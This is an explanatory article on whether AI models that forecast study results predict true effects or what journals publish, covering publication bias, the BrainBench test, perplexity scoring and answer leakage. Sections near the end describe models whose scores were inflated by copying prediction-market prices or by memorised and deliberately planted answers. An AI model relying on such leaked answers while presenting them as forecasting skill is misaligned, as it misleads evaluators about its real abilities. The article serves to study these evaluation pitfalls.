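# Do AI models that forecast study results predict the world or the scientific literature?

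## What is the difference between predicting a published result and predicting what is true?

Large language models are AI systems that learn statistical patterns from very large collections of text, including scientific papers. They can forecast what a planned study will find from a description of it, and researchers have tested such forecasts in neuroscience, the social sciences, economics, medicine and biology. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) reported in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* that models outscored human neuroscientists by 81% to 63% on one of these tests, BrainBench.

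Most tests of this kind score a model against published results. A published result can differ from the true effect because of what the researchers happened to find, what they chose to write up, and what a journal accepted. A model could score well by predicting how brains, pupils or markets behave, or by predicting what papers about them usually report. The two skills overlap, since much of what papers report is true, and telling them apart requires some statistics.

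### From a true effect to a training text

Suppose a school district wants to know whether a reading programme raises test scores. The true effect is the difference the programme makes to the scores of the district's pupils, say 0.10 standard deviations (SD), which would move an average pupil from the 50th to the 54th percentile. The SD measures how widely scores spread, and dividing the difference by it lets researchers compare effects on different tests. A single study can only estimate the true effect.

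Researchers pick 400 pupils, give the programme to a random half, and compare the two groups. Because chance decides which pupils are in each group, the estimate typically misses the true effect by about 0.10 SD (the standard error). If they repeated the experiment many times, 95% of their estimates would fall between roughly −0.10 and 0.30 SD. A poor reading test, or pupils dropping out of one group more than the other, could add errors that do not average out.

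By convention, a result is statistically significant if an estimate at least that far from zero would occur less than 5% of the time when the true effect was zero. In this experiment, the estimate has to be more than about 0.20 SD from zero. Power, the chance that a study reaches significance when the effect is real, is only 17% here. That is low but not unrealistically so. *It must be very hard to publish null results* (Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock, 2026) uses 25% as the average for political science.

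The estimate becomes a reported result when the authors decide which outcomes, subgroups and statistical models to present. If overall reading scores barely move, vocabulary scores among the younger pupils might, and the authors can report those instead. Authors have many such choices. *Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) summarises SCORE, a programme that checked claims from the social and behavioural sciences. Only about a third of the claims proved robust when independent analysts reanalysed the data. Preregistration, which means publicly recording hypotheses and planned analyses before seeing the data, limits these choices.

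Another difference comes from publication bias, the tendency of positive or striking results to be published more often than null ones (results that show no significant effect). *Publication bias in the social sciences* (Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits, 2014) followed all 221 studies in a programme of survey experiments. The publication rate was 40 percentage points higher for strong results than for null ones. The gap in how often researchers wrote up their results at all was even wider, at 60 points, so much of the loss happened before any journal saw a manuscript. *The file drawer problem in social science survey experiments* (Moniz, Druckman and Freese, 2025) found the same bias in later projects from the programme, though it was substantially weaker. Preregistration alone does not oblige anyone to publish. A Registered Report comes closer, because the journal commits to the paper before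 the results exist. Briggs and colleagues cite a comparison in psychology in which 96% of standard articles had significant results, compared with 44% of Registered Reports.

A replication repeats a study on new data to see whether the original claim holds. Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, attempted to replicate 274 positive claims and found a statistically significant result in the original pattern for 151. The success rate depends on how success is judged, and it ranged from 29% to 75% across thirteen methods. A replication is also an estimate with its own sampling error, but it provides a check on the original result.

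Finally, a model's training data includes the text of published papers but not unpublished studies. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 26 models to propose hypotheses for puzzles drawn from real papers. The human authors hypothesized no effect in only 0.8% of papers, and every model did so even less often. In 90.6% of the cases where the human authors hypothesized no effect, no model did. Bao and colleagues suggest that one cause is the lack of null results in the training data, though they did not isolate it. Proposing a hypothesis is also a different task from forecasting a result, but the pattern is what we would expect from models trained on a literature that leaves out null results.

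### The two targets

Write *d* for the description of a study, *θ* for the true effect, *R* for the reported result, and *P* = 1 if the study reaches print. The notation E[A | B] means the average of A over the cases where B holds. A model that learns only from papers learns to approximate

E[*R* | *d*, *P* = 1],

the expected reported result, given the description and given publication. A researcher deciding whether to run the study, or a district deciding whether to buy the programme, wants

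E[*θ* | *d*],

the expected true effect given the description alone. The difference between them splits into two parts:

(E[*R* | *d*, *P* = 1] − E[*R* | *d*]) + (E[*R* | *d*] − E[*θ* | *d*]).

The first bracket contains the effect of selective publication, and the second contains the effects of design flaws and reporting choices. Ordinary sampling error averages out of the second bracket because lucky and unlucky estimates cancel, but it remains in the first because the lucky estimates are the ones that get published.

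Andrews and Kasy (2017), in *Identification of and correction for publication bias*, give the first bracket an exact form. If a study with result *x* reaches print with probability *p*(*x*), and *f*(*x* | *θ*) is the distribution of results that the true effect would generate, then published results follow the distribution

*p*(*x*) · *f*(*x* | *θ*) / E[*p*(*X*) | *θ*].

Some results are more likely to be published than others, so the average published estimate can differ from the true effect. Andrews and Kasy give the example of a journal that publishes every significant result and a tenth of the others. If studies of the reading programme went through that journal, the average published estimate would be about 0.19 SD, although the true effect is 0.10 SD. A forecaster who predicts 0.19 is right on average about the literature, but leads the district to expect nearly twice the true benefit.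 This tenfold preference is mild compared with what Andrews and Kasy estimated from replication projects in economics and psychology, where significant results were over 30 times more likely to be published.

In the extreme case, published results are unrelated to what is true. Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, imagines a field in which no nutrient affects a certain tumour, yet papers link all 60 nutrients studied to it, with relative risks of 1.2 to 1.4. These numbers measure only the field's bias. A model trained on those papers would forecast a relative risk of about 1.3 for the next nutrient, and the next paper would probably report something similar, although the true relative risk is 1.

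Real models are less limited than the formula suggests, because their training data also includes textbooks, failed replications and complaints about publication bias. A model might therefore be able to predict what is true, rather than what was published, when asked. Whether models actually do this has to be tested.

### A thousand studies

A small example shows how far the targets can separate even when nobody cheats. Of 1,000 studies, 300 test real effects with 60% power, and 700 test effects that do not exist, with a 5% false-positive rate. Journals print all the significant results and a tenth of the rest. (The half studies are averages.)

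| | Run | Significant | Not significant | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real effect | 300 | 180 | 120 | 192 |
| No effect | 700 | 35 | 665 | 101.5 |
| Total | 1,000 | 215 | 785 | 293.5 |

A forecaster who knows nothing about the studies and predicts "significant" every time would be right for 73% of the published papers (215 of 293.5), but for only 21.5% of all the studies that researchers ran. A real effect exists in only 30% of all the studies run.

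Of the 215 significant results, 180 (84%) reflect real effects, the same share that Ioannidis's formula gives for these inputs, so this literature is not especially unreliable. The forecaster's 73% comes from null results going unpublished, and it would drop to 21.5% if journals published everything. If researchers also turned one in ten of their non-significant results into significant ones through biased analysis, the share of significant results that reflect real effects would fall from 84% to 65%.

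Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, proposes measuring this distortion with the "null result gap", which is the share of the literature's hypotheses that papers present as successful minus the share that are true or replicate. Chauhan's rough figure for psychology is 0.92 − 0.36 = 0.56. In the example above, the gap is only 0.08, since 73% of published studies look positive and 65% concern real effects. That is a fair measure for someone reading old papers, but someone planning a new study faces the larger gap between 73% and 30%, because a new study has not been selected for publication.

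The example borrows a simplification from Ioannidis, whose model treats every hypothesis as either true or false, as *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* points out. Critics have also called the model's assumptions pessimistic. Real effects vary in size, and many are too small to matter, so the researcher's target above is an expected effect size rather than a yes or no.

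### Scoring a forecast

The Brier score is the average squared gap between forecast probabilities and outcomes, with outcomes coded as 1 or 0. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. Scores should be compared with a baseline, a simple rule that a useful forecast must beat. Calibration is how closely forecast probabilities match the frequency of outcomes. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the studies given a 70% chance should come out positive. Someone who gives every study in the example a 73% chance of significance is perfectly calibrated on the published papers, with a Brier score of 0.20. On all the studies run, the same forecasts score 0.44, much worse than always saying 50%.

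AUC is the chance that a forecaster ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, and guessing scores 0.5. The constant 73% forecast also scores 0.5 on either set of studies, so knowing how often papers report success does not raise AUC on its own. But AUC ignores the size of the probabilities. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol biological hypotheses, half of which the data supported. The models reached AUCs of 0.75 and 0.74, but their Brier scores were not significantly better than that of a constant 50% forecast.

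For effect sizes, many researchers report correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together. A forecaster who doubled every true effect would still have a correlation of exactly 1 with the true effects, so a high correlation cannot show that a model has avoided the exaggeration in published estimates. Squared error can help show this because it depends on how far each forecast is from the result. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, compares the squared errors of AI forecasts with those of two baselines, always predicting zero and predicting the average effect in the other papers. Vivalt also subtracts each study's squared standard error to remove the noise in its estimate. For the reading programme, this noise would give even a forecast of the exact true effect an average squared error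 of 0.01. The remainder measures error about the true effect, as long as the estimates are unbiased and nobody has selected them for their size.

### Four explanations of a high score

A model that predicts what is true should distinguish real effects from null ones across all the studies in a fixed set, including unpublished ones. Its forecasts should also match the results of large replications at least as well as they match those of the original papers.

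If a model scores well because of publication bias, its accuracy will be high on positive findings and very low on null ones. A high score on positive findings alone is therefore weak evidence that the model predicts what is true. In *BioStudyBench*, Li, Karim and Gensbigler (2026) gave GPT-6 Sol only the research questions of 2,131 biomedical papers that appeared after its training. It reported no knowledge of 85% of the findings, yet it matched the direction and significance of 83% of the non-null ones. Always predicting "significant" would get the significance of every non-null finding right, but predicting direction is harder and requires some knowledge of biology or of what biologists tend to report. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) proposes a cleaner test, which would give models only the information available at the start of 200 to 500 completed trials from a public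 registry and check whether they overestimate the failed trials' chances of success.

A research field's usual hypotheses, sample sizes and phrasing hint at a study's result. Fanelli (2010), in *"Positive" Results Increase Down the Hierarchy of the Sciences*, found that 84% of 2,434 papers reported full or partial support for their hypothesis, with rates that differed between disciplines, so even the name of the discipline helps predict the result. Some of these hints are also evidence about the world, because researchers tend to have reasons for the direction they predict. The problem arises when a model predicts that a new idea will succeed because a scientist described it in hopeful language. To detect this, testers can reword the description, reverse the stated hypothesis, or check how well a simple program predicts results from the vocabulary alone.

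The last explanation, leakage, covers any route by which the answer, or a hint of it, reaches the model before it forecasts, including routes other than the model's memory. Fezzi (2026), in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, asked four models whether late-stage cancer trials would run to completion, and found that the trial registry's enrolment field leaked the answer. For a trial that stopped early, the field records how many patients had joined by then. The ratio of actual to planned enrolment alone reached an AUC of 0.755. Without the enrolment data, the models scored 0.72 to 0.90 on older trials and 0.57 to 0.72 on trials that became final after December 2025.

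That drop can reflect stale knowledge as well as leakage, because a model's legitimate knowledge becomes less useful for questions further from its training. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) prove that scores and outcomes alone are not enough to determine how much of the drop comes from leakage. In their data, four of five models did worse on later questions about world events, even though none could have seen any of the answers. Separating staleness from leakage requires an outside reference, such as a comparable model whose training ended earlier.

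### Post-cutoff tests and frozen forecasts

Developers publish a knowledge cutoff for most models, the date when the training data is said to end. A post-cutoff test uses results first made public after that date, even if the tester collects the forecasts later. BioStudyBench and Vivalt's study both use this design. It is quick and guards against most memorisation, but it depends on dates that can be wrong. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) treats stated cutoffs as guidelines and recommends a buffer of a few months. Results can also become public before the paper is published. BioStudyBench excluded 95 candidates because a preprint had appeared before the window opened.

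A frozen forecast is recorded before anyone outside the study could know the result. The general method is to ask about unresolved questions and wait for the answers, which Paleka and colleagues call the gold standard for evaluating forecasters. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) outlines a version for science. Testers timestamp the model, prompts, inputs and forecasts before collecting any of the target papers, then score the forecasts under rules fixed in advance. A result that nobody has released cannot leak into the forecast, even if the developer's stated training cutoff is wrong.

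Neither design removes publication bias by itself. A post-cutoff test built from papers includes only published studies, and so does a frozen forecast scored against whatever papers later appear, so a model can still raise its score in both by favoring the answer "significant". To remove that advantage, testers have to fix the list of studies at the start and obtain the result of every one, including those the researchers never write up.

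## What did the test on which AI models beat neuroscientists measure?

BrainBench, the test on which models outscored human neuroscientists, has 200 main items. Each is based on the abstract, or opening summary, of a paper that the *Journal of Neuroscience* published in 2023. Neuroscientists working with Luo and colleagues wrote a second version of each abstract, changing the results but not the background or methods. For example, they might swap the roles of two brain regions or change "decreases" to "increases", then adjust other sentences to keep the text coherent. The test-taker sees both versions and has to pick the original.

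Luo and colleagues recruited 202 neuroscience experts online and kept the 171 who passed checks for attention and cheating. These experts had ten years' experience on average, and most were doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers or academic staff. Each judged nine pairs of abstracts, six from the main set, and rated their confidence and expertise on every pair. The researchers excluded any answer where the expert recognised the study.

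The experts averaged 63.4%, where guessing would give 50%. Their average rose to 66.2% when counting only the fifth of answers for which they rated their own expertise highest. The 15 models, all versions of Llama 2, Falcon, Galactica or Mistral, averaged 81.4%, and each beat the experts in every subfield. Someone who guessed whenever they didn't know the answer would need to know about 126 of the 200 answers to match the models' average, and about 54 to match the experts'.

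Size made little difference above 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and versions tuned for conversation did worse than the untuned ones. Luo and colleagues also trained one of the smaller models, Mistral-7B, on a further 1.3 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from neuroscience papers. The resulting model, BrainGPT, scored 3 percentage points higher than the original. *How AI Tools Are Shaping the Future of Neuroscience*, Smith's interview with the lead author, gives BrainGPT's accuracy as 86%.

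### Choosing the less surprising text

Nobody asked the models which abstract was real. Luo and colleagues fed in each version separately and measured its perplexity, which is roughly how surprising a text is to a model. A language model gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. For a text of *t* tokens, perplexity is

exp(−(1/*t*) · Σ log *p*(*xᵢ* | earlier tokens)),

or one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities. The version with the lower perplexity counted as the model's choice.

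Suppose the text were four tokens long, "blocking it impaired memory", and a model gave these tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5. Their product is 0.02, so the perplexity is (1/0.02)^¼ ≈ 2.66. In the altered version, "improved" replaces "impaired" and gets a probability of 0.1, so the product falls to 0.005 and the perplexity rises to 3.76. The version with the lower perplexity counts as the model's answer, so the model scores a point if the paper reported impairment. In a real abstract, the altered word also changes the probabilities of everything after it. Luo and colleagues followed the running totals for one model and found that, of the abstracts it had wrong at the first altered word, it had a fifth right by the end.

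The two versions share their background and methods, so the comparison depends on which results the model assigns a higher probability after that opening. The scoring therefore uses the probability of the reported result *R*, given the description *d* and the fact of publication, and does not use the true effect *θ*.

Luo and colleagues used the gap between the two perplexities as a measure of confidence. Accuracy rose with this gap for all 15 models, and the experts' accuracy rose with their own confidence ratings. The paper calls this calibration, in a looser sense than a match between stated probabilities and outcomes, because a perplexity gap is not a probability. A user could reasonably trust answers with a wide gap more, but could not tell from the gap alone how often those answers would be right.

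### What the controls rule out

Odd wording in the edited sentences cannot explain the models' full score. A person who reverses a result may leave behind a phrase that no neuroscientist would naturally write, so Luo and colleagues tested whether the models were merely noticing the edits. They showed the models only the altered sentences and their originals, without the rest of the abstract, and accuracy dropped sharply. The models also beat the experts on 100 extra items for which GPT-4, an OpenAI model, had written the false versions.

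Context might also help simply because it is neuroscience text, whatever study it describes. When the researchers mixed in sentences from other abstracts in the same subfield, models were less accurate than with the proper context but more accurate than with none. Some of the benefit of context is therefore general, and the rest comes from details of the particular study. These details include what the experimenters did to the animals or volunteers, but they can also include background sentences that hint at the expected result. This control cannot separate the effects of the two.

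One of three further checks for memorisation, the zlib–perplexity ratio, compares how well a model predicts a text with how well zlib, an ordinary compression program that isn't trained on any data, compresses it. The ratio is high when a text is hard to compress but easy for the model to predict, which suggests that the model was trained on it. The Gettysburg Address, which probably appears many times in training data, showed this pattern, and the BrainBench abstracts did not. But the check cannot rule out that the models were trained on the abstracts. For some models, Luo and colleagues knew what the training data contained, and papers in it had much the same ratios as papers outside it. The researchers suggest that a model trained on a paper only once learns general patterns from it without storing its wording.

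Luo and colleagues also checked whether earlier items were easier for the models than later ones. According to them, the training data of Llama 2, Galactica and Falcon ended in 2022 (Mistral's cutoff is unknown). That data should not contain abstracts from a 2023 journal, but it could contain preprints, the drafts that many scientists post online before publication. If preprints had helped, the January abstracts should have been easier than the October ones, because more of them would have had a preprint online before the cutoff. The correlation between date and difficulty was between −0.03 and 0.03 for the three models they checked. With 200 items, the margin of error on such a correlation is about 0.14 either way, so the result rules out a strong effect of preprints but not a weak one.

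The best evidence against memorisation comes from a model whose entire training data the researchers controlled. In *Matching domain experts by training from scratch on domain knowledge*, Luo, Sun and Love (2024) trained a small version of GPT-2, a 2019 design, from scratch on only neuroscience papers from 2002 to 2022. The training data contained no preprints and no BrainBench items. The small model has 124 million parameters, about a fiftieth as many as the smallest model in the main comparison. It matched the experts, and a larger version beat them.

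| Test-taker | Accuracy on the 200 main items |
|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters, neuroscience papers only | 63% |
| Human experts | 63.4% |
| Human experts, top fifth by self-rated expertise | 66.2% |
| TinyLlama, 1.1 billion parameters | 70.5% |
| GPT-2, 774 million parameters, neuroscience papers only | 72% |
| Average of the 15 models | 81.4% |
| Phi-3, 3.8 billion parameters | 82.5% |

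So a model can beat the experts without having seen the answers. The larger GPT-2 still scored 9 points below the average of the 15 models. Luo and colleagues attribute this gap to model size and the quality of the training data, citing Phi-3, a small Microsoft model with carefully selected training data. But Phi-3 came out in April 2024, when all the test abstracts were already public, so it could have been trained on them.

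The GPT-2 model was small, with little ability to reason through an experiment, and was trained only on neuroscience text. Luo, Sun and Love suggest that statistical patterns in a specialist literature may be enough for expert-level scores. They also wonder whether many discoveries are largely "iterations of noisy signals from decades of scientific literature".

### Different mistakes

If models and experts drew on the same knowledge, they should struggle with the same items. Luo and colleagues ranked the items by difficulty for each model, using the perplexity gap, and for the experts, using the share who answered correctly. The average correlation was 0.75 between the rankings of two models, but only 0.15 between those of a model and the experts.

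The correlation of 0.15 is low partly because of noise. The experts gave 1,011 answers on 200 items, or about five per item, which is too few to measure an item's difficulty well. This noise pulls the correlation towards zero, so the true correlation is probably higher than 0.15, though it is unlikely to be close to 0.75.

Agreement between the models is not extra evidence that they are right. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), 15 experts guessed the winners of A/B tests, in which a company shows two versions of a web page to random groups of visitors. The experts shared a theory of what ought to work and agreed with one another well beyond chance (a kappa of 0.53, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), yet their majority vote was right on only 24 of 50 tests. The BrainBench models, unlike those experts, did match the answer key. But they learned from overlapping collections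 of text, so they will tend to make the same mistakes where that text is misleading.

Because experts and models make different mistakes, combining their answers can improve accuracy. Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, did this with logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. Each team member's answer is entered as a number whose sign shows their choice and whose size shows their confidence, and the regression learns how much weight to give each member. Adding a human improved every team of models, and a human with one model did better than two models together. When the researchers ignored confidence, teams with a human no longer reliably beat teams without one.

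Yáñez and colleagues deliberately chose conditions in which experts were more likely to add something to the models' predictions, since a human may have nothing to add to a much stronger model. They used the 100 items written by GPT-4, on which the gap between humans and models was smaller, and three Llama 2 chat models that were not among the best performers. Their result shows that experts know something these models missed, but it does not show that an expert would improve the predictions of the best model available today.

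### Models trained on backward text

In *Beyond Human-Like Processing*, Luo, Ramscar and Love (2024) trained GPT-2 models on the same neuroscience papers with all the characters in reverse order. No human language works this way, and a neuroscientist could not learn from such text. The backward models still scored slightly higher on BrainBench than the forward ones, though the difference was not significant, and the largest backward model beat the human experts.

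*Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2025), by the same three researchers and a new colleague, corrected flaws in the experiment. The earlier study had left out the token marking the start of a text. It had also split forward and backward text into tokens differently, so the two kinds of model had not processed the same sequences. The team trained 27 new models, some on forward text, some on backward text and some on scrambled text, and again found no significant difference in accuracy between the forward and backward models. The scrambled models could not take the test. The new study did not reproduce the earlier finding that backward models agreed with the experts about difficulty less than forward models did. The correlations with the experts had been 0.05 for backward models and 0.13 for forward models, and were now 0.10 and 0.12.

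A sceptic can read this as evidence that the models understand nothing and score well on BrainBench just by picking up regularities in text, whatever order it is in. Luo, Ramscar and Love partly agree. They describe language models as "general pattern learning machines" and warn against treating the models' success as a sign of human-like thinking, but they reject the view that the models are mere parrots.

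The other reading starts from the fact that reversing a text destroys no information. For any method *A* and result *B*,

P(*A*, *B*) = P(*A*) · P(*B* | *A*) = P(*B*) · P(*A* | *B*),

so the two are equally likely to occur together whichever one the model meets first. Luo, Xu and colleagues prove the general version of this for any ordering of tokens. If damage to a certain brain region really does impair memory, papers will report the two together, and a model can learn the connection from either end. The backward models are good evidence against human-like reading. They do not help us decide whether the patterns come from brains or from the habits of people who write about brains, because both would survive the reversal.

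### The published abstract as the answer key

The test counted an answer as correct if it matched the published abstract, and nobody replicated any of the 200 findings for the test. Suppose, for illustration, that 80 of the 200 published effects do not exist. For those items, the original and reversed abstracts are both false, so someone with perfect knowledge of the brain could only guess between them. That person would get 120 + 40 = 160 items right, or 80%, which is slightly worse than the average model, while someone who knew exactly what the journal had printed would score 100%.

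A related problem is that the false versions are only known to differ from what the authors reported. Luo and colleagues included a warning about this when they prompted GPT-4 to write test items. For example, a brain-imaging abstract on learning might mention activity in the hippocampus but not that the striatum was active too. An altered abstract that moved the activity to the striatum would then be true of the brain but count as false on the test.

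Both versions of a BrainBench abstract usually claim some positive finding, so a model gains nothing by always predicting a significant result. For the same reason, the test provides very little evidence about whether models can predict null results.

A test-taker might also do about as well as the models did by always picking the version that fits the authors' hypothesis. Authors usually report support for their own hypothesis, as Fanelli found, and the background section often reveals what it is. The experts could have used this strategy too but scored only 63%, so the hypotheses may be harder to spot than this suggests. Testers could find out by rewriting the backgrounds to hide or reverse what the authors expected, which none of the controls did.

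Separate evidence suggests that perplexity partly measures convention. Zhang and Evans (2025), in *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact*, calculated it for the abstracts of more than two million papers published after five models had finished training. Papers on year-end lists of breakthroughs had higher perplexity than usual, as did papers that a panel of scientists called surprising. The papers with the highest perplexity were over-represented among both the most celebrated and the most discounted work. Zhang and Evans compared different papers, whereas BrainBench compares two endings of the same paper, so their result does not directly apply to BrainBench. But it suggests that always choosing the less surprising text will fail most often on unexpected discoveries, which scientists would most like to predict.

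A model that has learned the patterns in neuroscience papers will also have learned many facts about the brain, but a BrainBench answer earns the same credit whether it reflects one of those facts or an error the model shares with the papers.

### What the authors make of it

Luo and colleagues set out to recover patterns in the literature, which they consider useful in itself. They suspect that prediction in neuroscience depends on many weak signals scattered across subfields, more than any person could read. On this view, blending sources makes a model worse at citing accurately but better at forecasting. They hope that such forecasts will help researchers decide which experiment to run next. The method is not specific to neuroscience, and *SciPredict* (2026) tests outcome prediction in the natural sciences.

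They also warn that scientists might abandon a study because a model predicts it will fail, when the prediction only reflects a gap or an error in the literature. Such a study could have led to a breakthrough. A result that a model predicts with high confidence might be only a small advance.

Bradley Love, the paper's senior author, said more bluntly in touchNEUROLOGY's *BrainGPT*, a podcast interview from November 2024, that the scores show the scientific literature to be "somewhat redundant", since the models simply prefer results that follow the pattern. He thought scientists might find it disconcerting that earlier work had so strongly indicated much of what they publish. The test can't support so strong a claim, because picking the right result out of two is much easier than predicting it from nothing. The two options already reveal which brain regions and outcomes matter. Even on this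 easier task, the models were wrong nearly one time in five.

Love also suggested that scientists could use such models to judge how likely a finding is to replicate. BrainBench provides no evidence for this. A finding that fits its field's expectations would have low perplexity whether or not it was true. Luo told Smith that direct experimental evidence remains irreplaceable.

The 15 models are now several generations old, but running their successors on the same 200 items would not settle much. The abstracts and the answers have been online for years, so newer models may well have trained on them. Perplexity scoring also requires access to a model's token probabilities, which rules out many commercial systems. (Readers may come across high or low scores for recent models on *BrainBench* (2026), but that is an unrelated test of skill with EEG recordings of brain activity.)

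*NIBench* (2026) gave recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, brain-imaging data and asked them to draw conclusions on three scientific questions. As a control, it also measured how accurate the models' conclusions were without any data. Comparing the two helps show how much of a model's accuracy comes from the data and how much comes from its prior expectations, which were all a model had on BrainBench.

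## Could the models have seen the answers?

Luo and colleagues got their best evidence against memorisation on BrainBench by training small models from scratch on papers they had chosen. People testing a commercial model can't choose its training data, and the developer rarely discloses exactly what that data included. They have to work out whether an answer could have reached the model, and how much it would have raised the score.

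*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of leakage by how the answer reaches the model. In parametric leakage, the answer comes from the training data and ends up in the model's parameters. In feature leakage, the answer is in the material the model receives when it makes the forecast, such as a study description or search results.

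### How answers reach a model

The simplest way for a model to have seen the answers is through a paper, preprint or registry record in its training data. Fezzi gave four models the designs of 675 cancer trials, without titles, registry numbers or enrolment, and asked whether they recognised the trials. The models returned the exact registry number for 43% to 69% of them. When Fezzi gave the models only the registry number and title, and invited them to use what they remembered, their AUC was within 0.016 of their AUC with the full record excluding enrolment. A high score on these trials is therefore weak evidence that a model can judge a trial's design.

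Findings often become public in talks, slides and conference papers long before a journal publishes them. In *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?*, Lu, Luo and Yu (2026) followed 276 finance papers from 2024 conferences that had posted the full text. Two years after the meetings, 249 had still not appeared in a journal. A tester who dated such papers by journal publication would treat them as new, although developers could have collected the text years earlier. Vivalt excluded economics experiments whose findings had become public earlier, and the models recalled results from some of those experiments.

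A model with web access may find the answer instead of predicting it. Testers often try to prevent this by limiting the search to pages from before the question opened. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested this method on 393 questions about world events. Google's date filter let through at least one page that directly revealed the answer for 41% of the questions, and DuckDuckGo's did for 55%. One such page was a missile database that first appeared in 2017 but listed launches through 2023. Another was a 2016 article whose "related articles" section mentioned a launch in December 2023. A model could also infer an answer from what a page left out. For example, a timeline of conflict between the US and Iran ran to 2025 and included no war, so there had probably not been one.

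El Lahib and colleagues then had a model forecast 93 of the questions, and search improved its forecasts only when the pages contained leaks. The model's Brier score was 0.108 when it read pages with strong leaks and 0.242 when it read only clean pages, about the same as with no pages.

People who already know an outcome can give it away in how they write the question. Paleka and colleagues cite a question about whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask this beforehand. Even weak classifiers reached over 80% accuracy on the dataset it came from. A study description written from the finished paper can give away the result in the same way. If the researchers measured ten outcomes and the description mentions only one, that outcome probably showed an effect.

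*Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (Park, Mendes and colleagues, 2025) used descriptions of this kind to test whether models could predict the scores of GPT-4 and GPT-4o on AI benchmarks. People who checked 60 of the descriptions found no scores left in them, but a description can hint at a result without containing a number.

Finally, a model can copy a human forecast. ForecastBench, a public test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, uses questions about events that have not happened yet. Half of the questions come from prediction markets and similar platforms, and forecasters see a recent market price, which can be read as a probability. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) found that 442 of 527 forecasters did significantly worse than the price. The institute also tests its own baseline models with and without the price, on an index where always answering 50% earns 50 points.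 They scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.93.

One model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it had seen. Dominus notes that a forecast's resemblance to the price does not prove the model copied it, and other entrants don't publish their prompts. But the comparison leaves little doubt that the baseline models got most of their apparent skill from the price. A test that showed models what experts expected a study to find would have the same problem.

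### How a little memory flatters a score

Suppose a model would honestly give a study a probability *p* of finding an effect. The outcome *y* is 1 if the study finds one and 0 if it does not. If memory moves the forecast a fraction *w* of the way to the outcome, the model answers

(1 − *w*)*p* + *wy*.

Its error shrinks from *p* − *y* to (1 − *w*)(*p* − *y*). If the expected squared error was *b*, it is now *b*(1 − *w*)², so the gain from memory is

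*b* − *b*(1 − *w*)² = *b* · *w*(2 − *w*).

A model that has no forecasting skill and predicts 50% for every study has a Brier score of 0.25. If memory moves each forecast a fifth of the way toward the correct answer (*w* = 0.2), the model predicts 60% for studies that found an effect and 40% for those that did not. Its Brier score becomes 0.25 × 0.8² = 0.16, and the tester reports skill that the model doesn't have. AUC is distorted even more in this example, rising from 0.5 to a perfect 1, because every positive study now ranks above every null one.

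Zhang and Stadie, who derive this formula, point out that partial memory helps disproportionately. Moving a forecast halfway to the outcome gives 75% of the gain from knowing the outcome completely.

The gain from memory is also largest where the forecast without it would have been worst. With *w* = 0.2, memory improves the score by only 0.004 if the model would otherwise have given 90% to something that happened, but by 0.29 if it would have given 10%. Memory therefore adds most to the score on surprising results, the ones researchers would most like a model to predict. The formula assumes that memory always moves the forecast towards the right answer, but a false rumour in the training data could move it away.

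### Planting the answers

Zhang and Stadie tested the formula by creating leaks. They started with 1,646 resolved yes-or-no questions from ForecastBench's archive, each with a known date and outcome. They took 988 questions on which an open-weight Qwen model was uncertain and trained two copies of the model on 95 million tokens each, including news-style documents about those questions. Only one copy's documents stated the outcomes. Each question had a random number of documents, from 0 to 64.

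Where there were no planted documents, the two copies did equally well. One document stating the outcome improved the Brier score by about 0.01, 16 documents by about 0.04, and 64 by 0.063. With 64 documents, the gain was 0.010 on the easiest fifth of questions and 0.128 on the hardest fifth. The formula predicted most of these gains within the margin of error, but overestimated the gain on the hardest questions, where the model had learned less from the documents.

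The copy without the answers also improved, with a Brier score 0.036 better than the original model's on the topics in the documents. This gain came from fresh background knowledge, not leakage.

Zhang and Stadie looked for leakage in models whose training data they could not see by checking for a sudden drop in performance at the training cutoff. Such a drop suggests leakage because legitimate knowledge should fade gradually, while memory of outcomes stops at the cutoff. The method worked on the twins but overstated the gain from memory. The drop was 0.052, but memory had improved forecasts on the planted questions by only 0.024 on average. One reason is that 83% of the planted outcomes were "no", so the model learned to lean towards "no" and did worse on later questions.

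They then compared four leading models (DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi-K2.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5) with models that should have no drop at the same dates. None of the four showed a significant drop at its own cutoff. A second method, which subtracts the before-and-after change of a comparison model, also found no significant leakage in five models. But the tests could reliably detect only effects of about 0.05 or more. Sixteen planted documents had added 0.04, so the tests could have missed leaks of that size in the real models.

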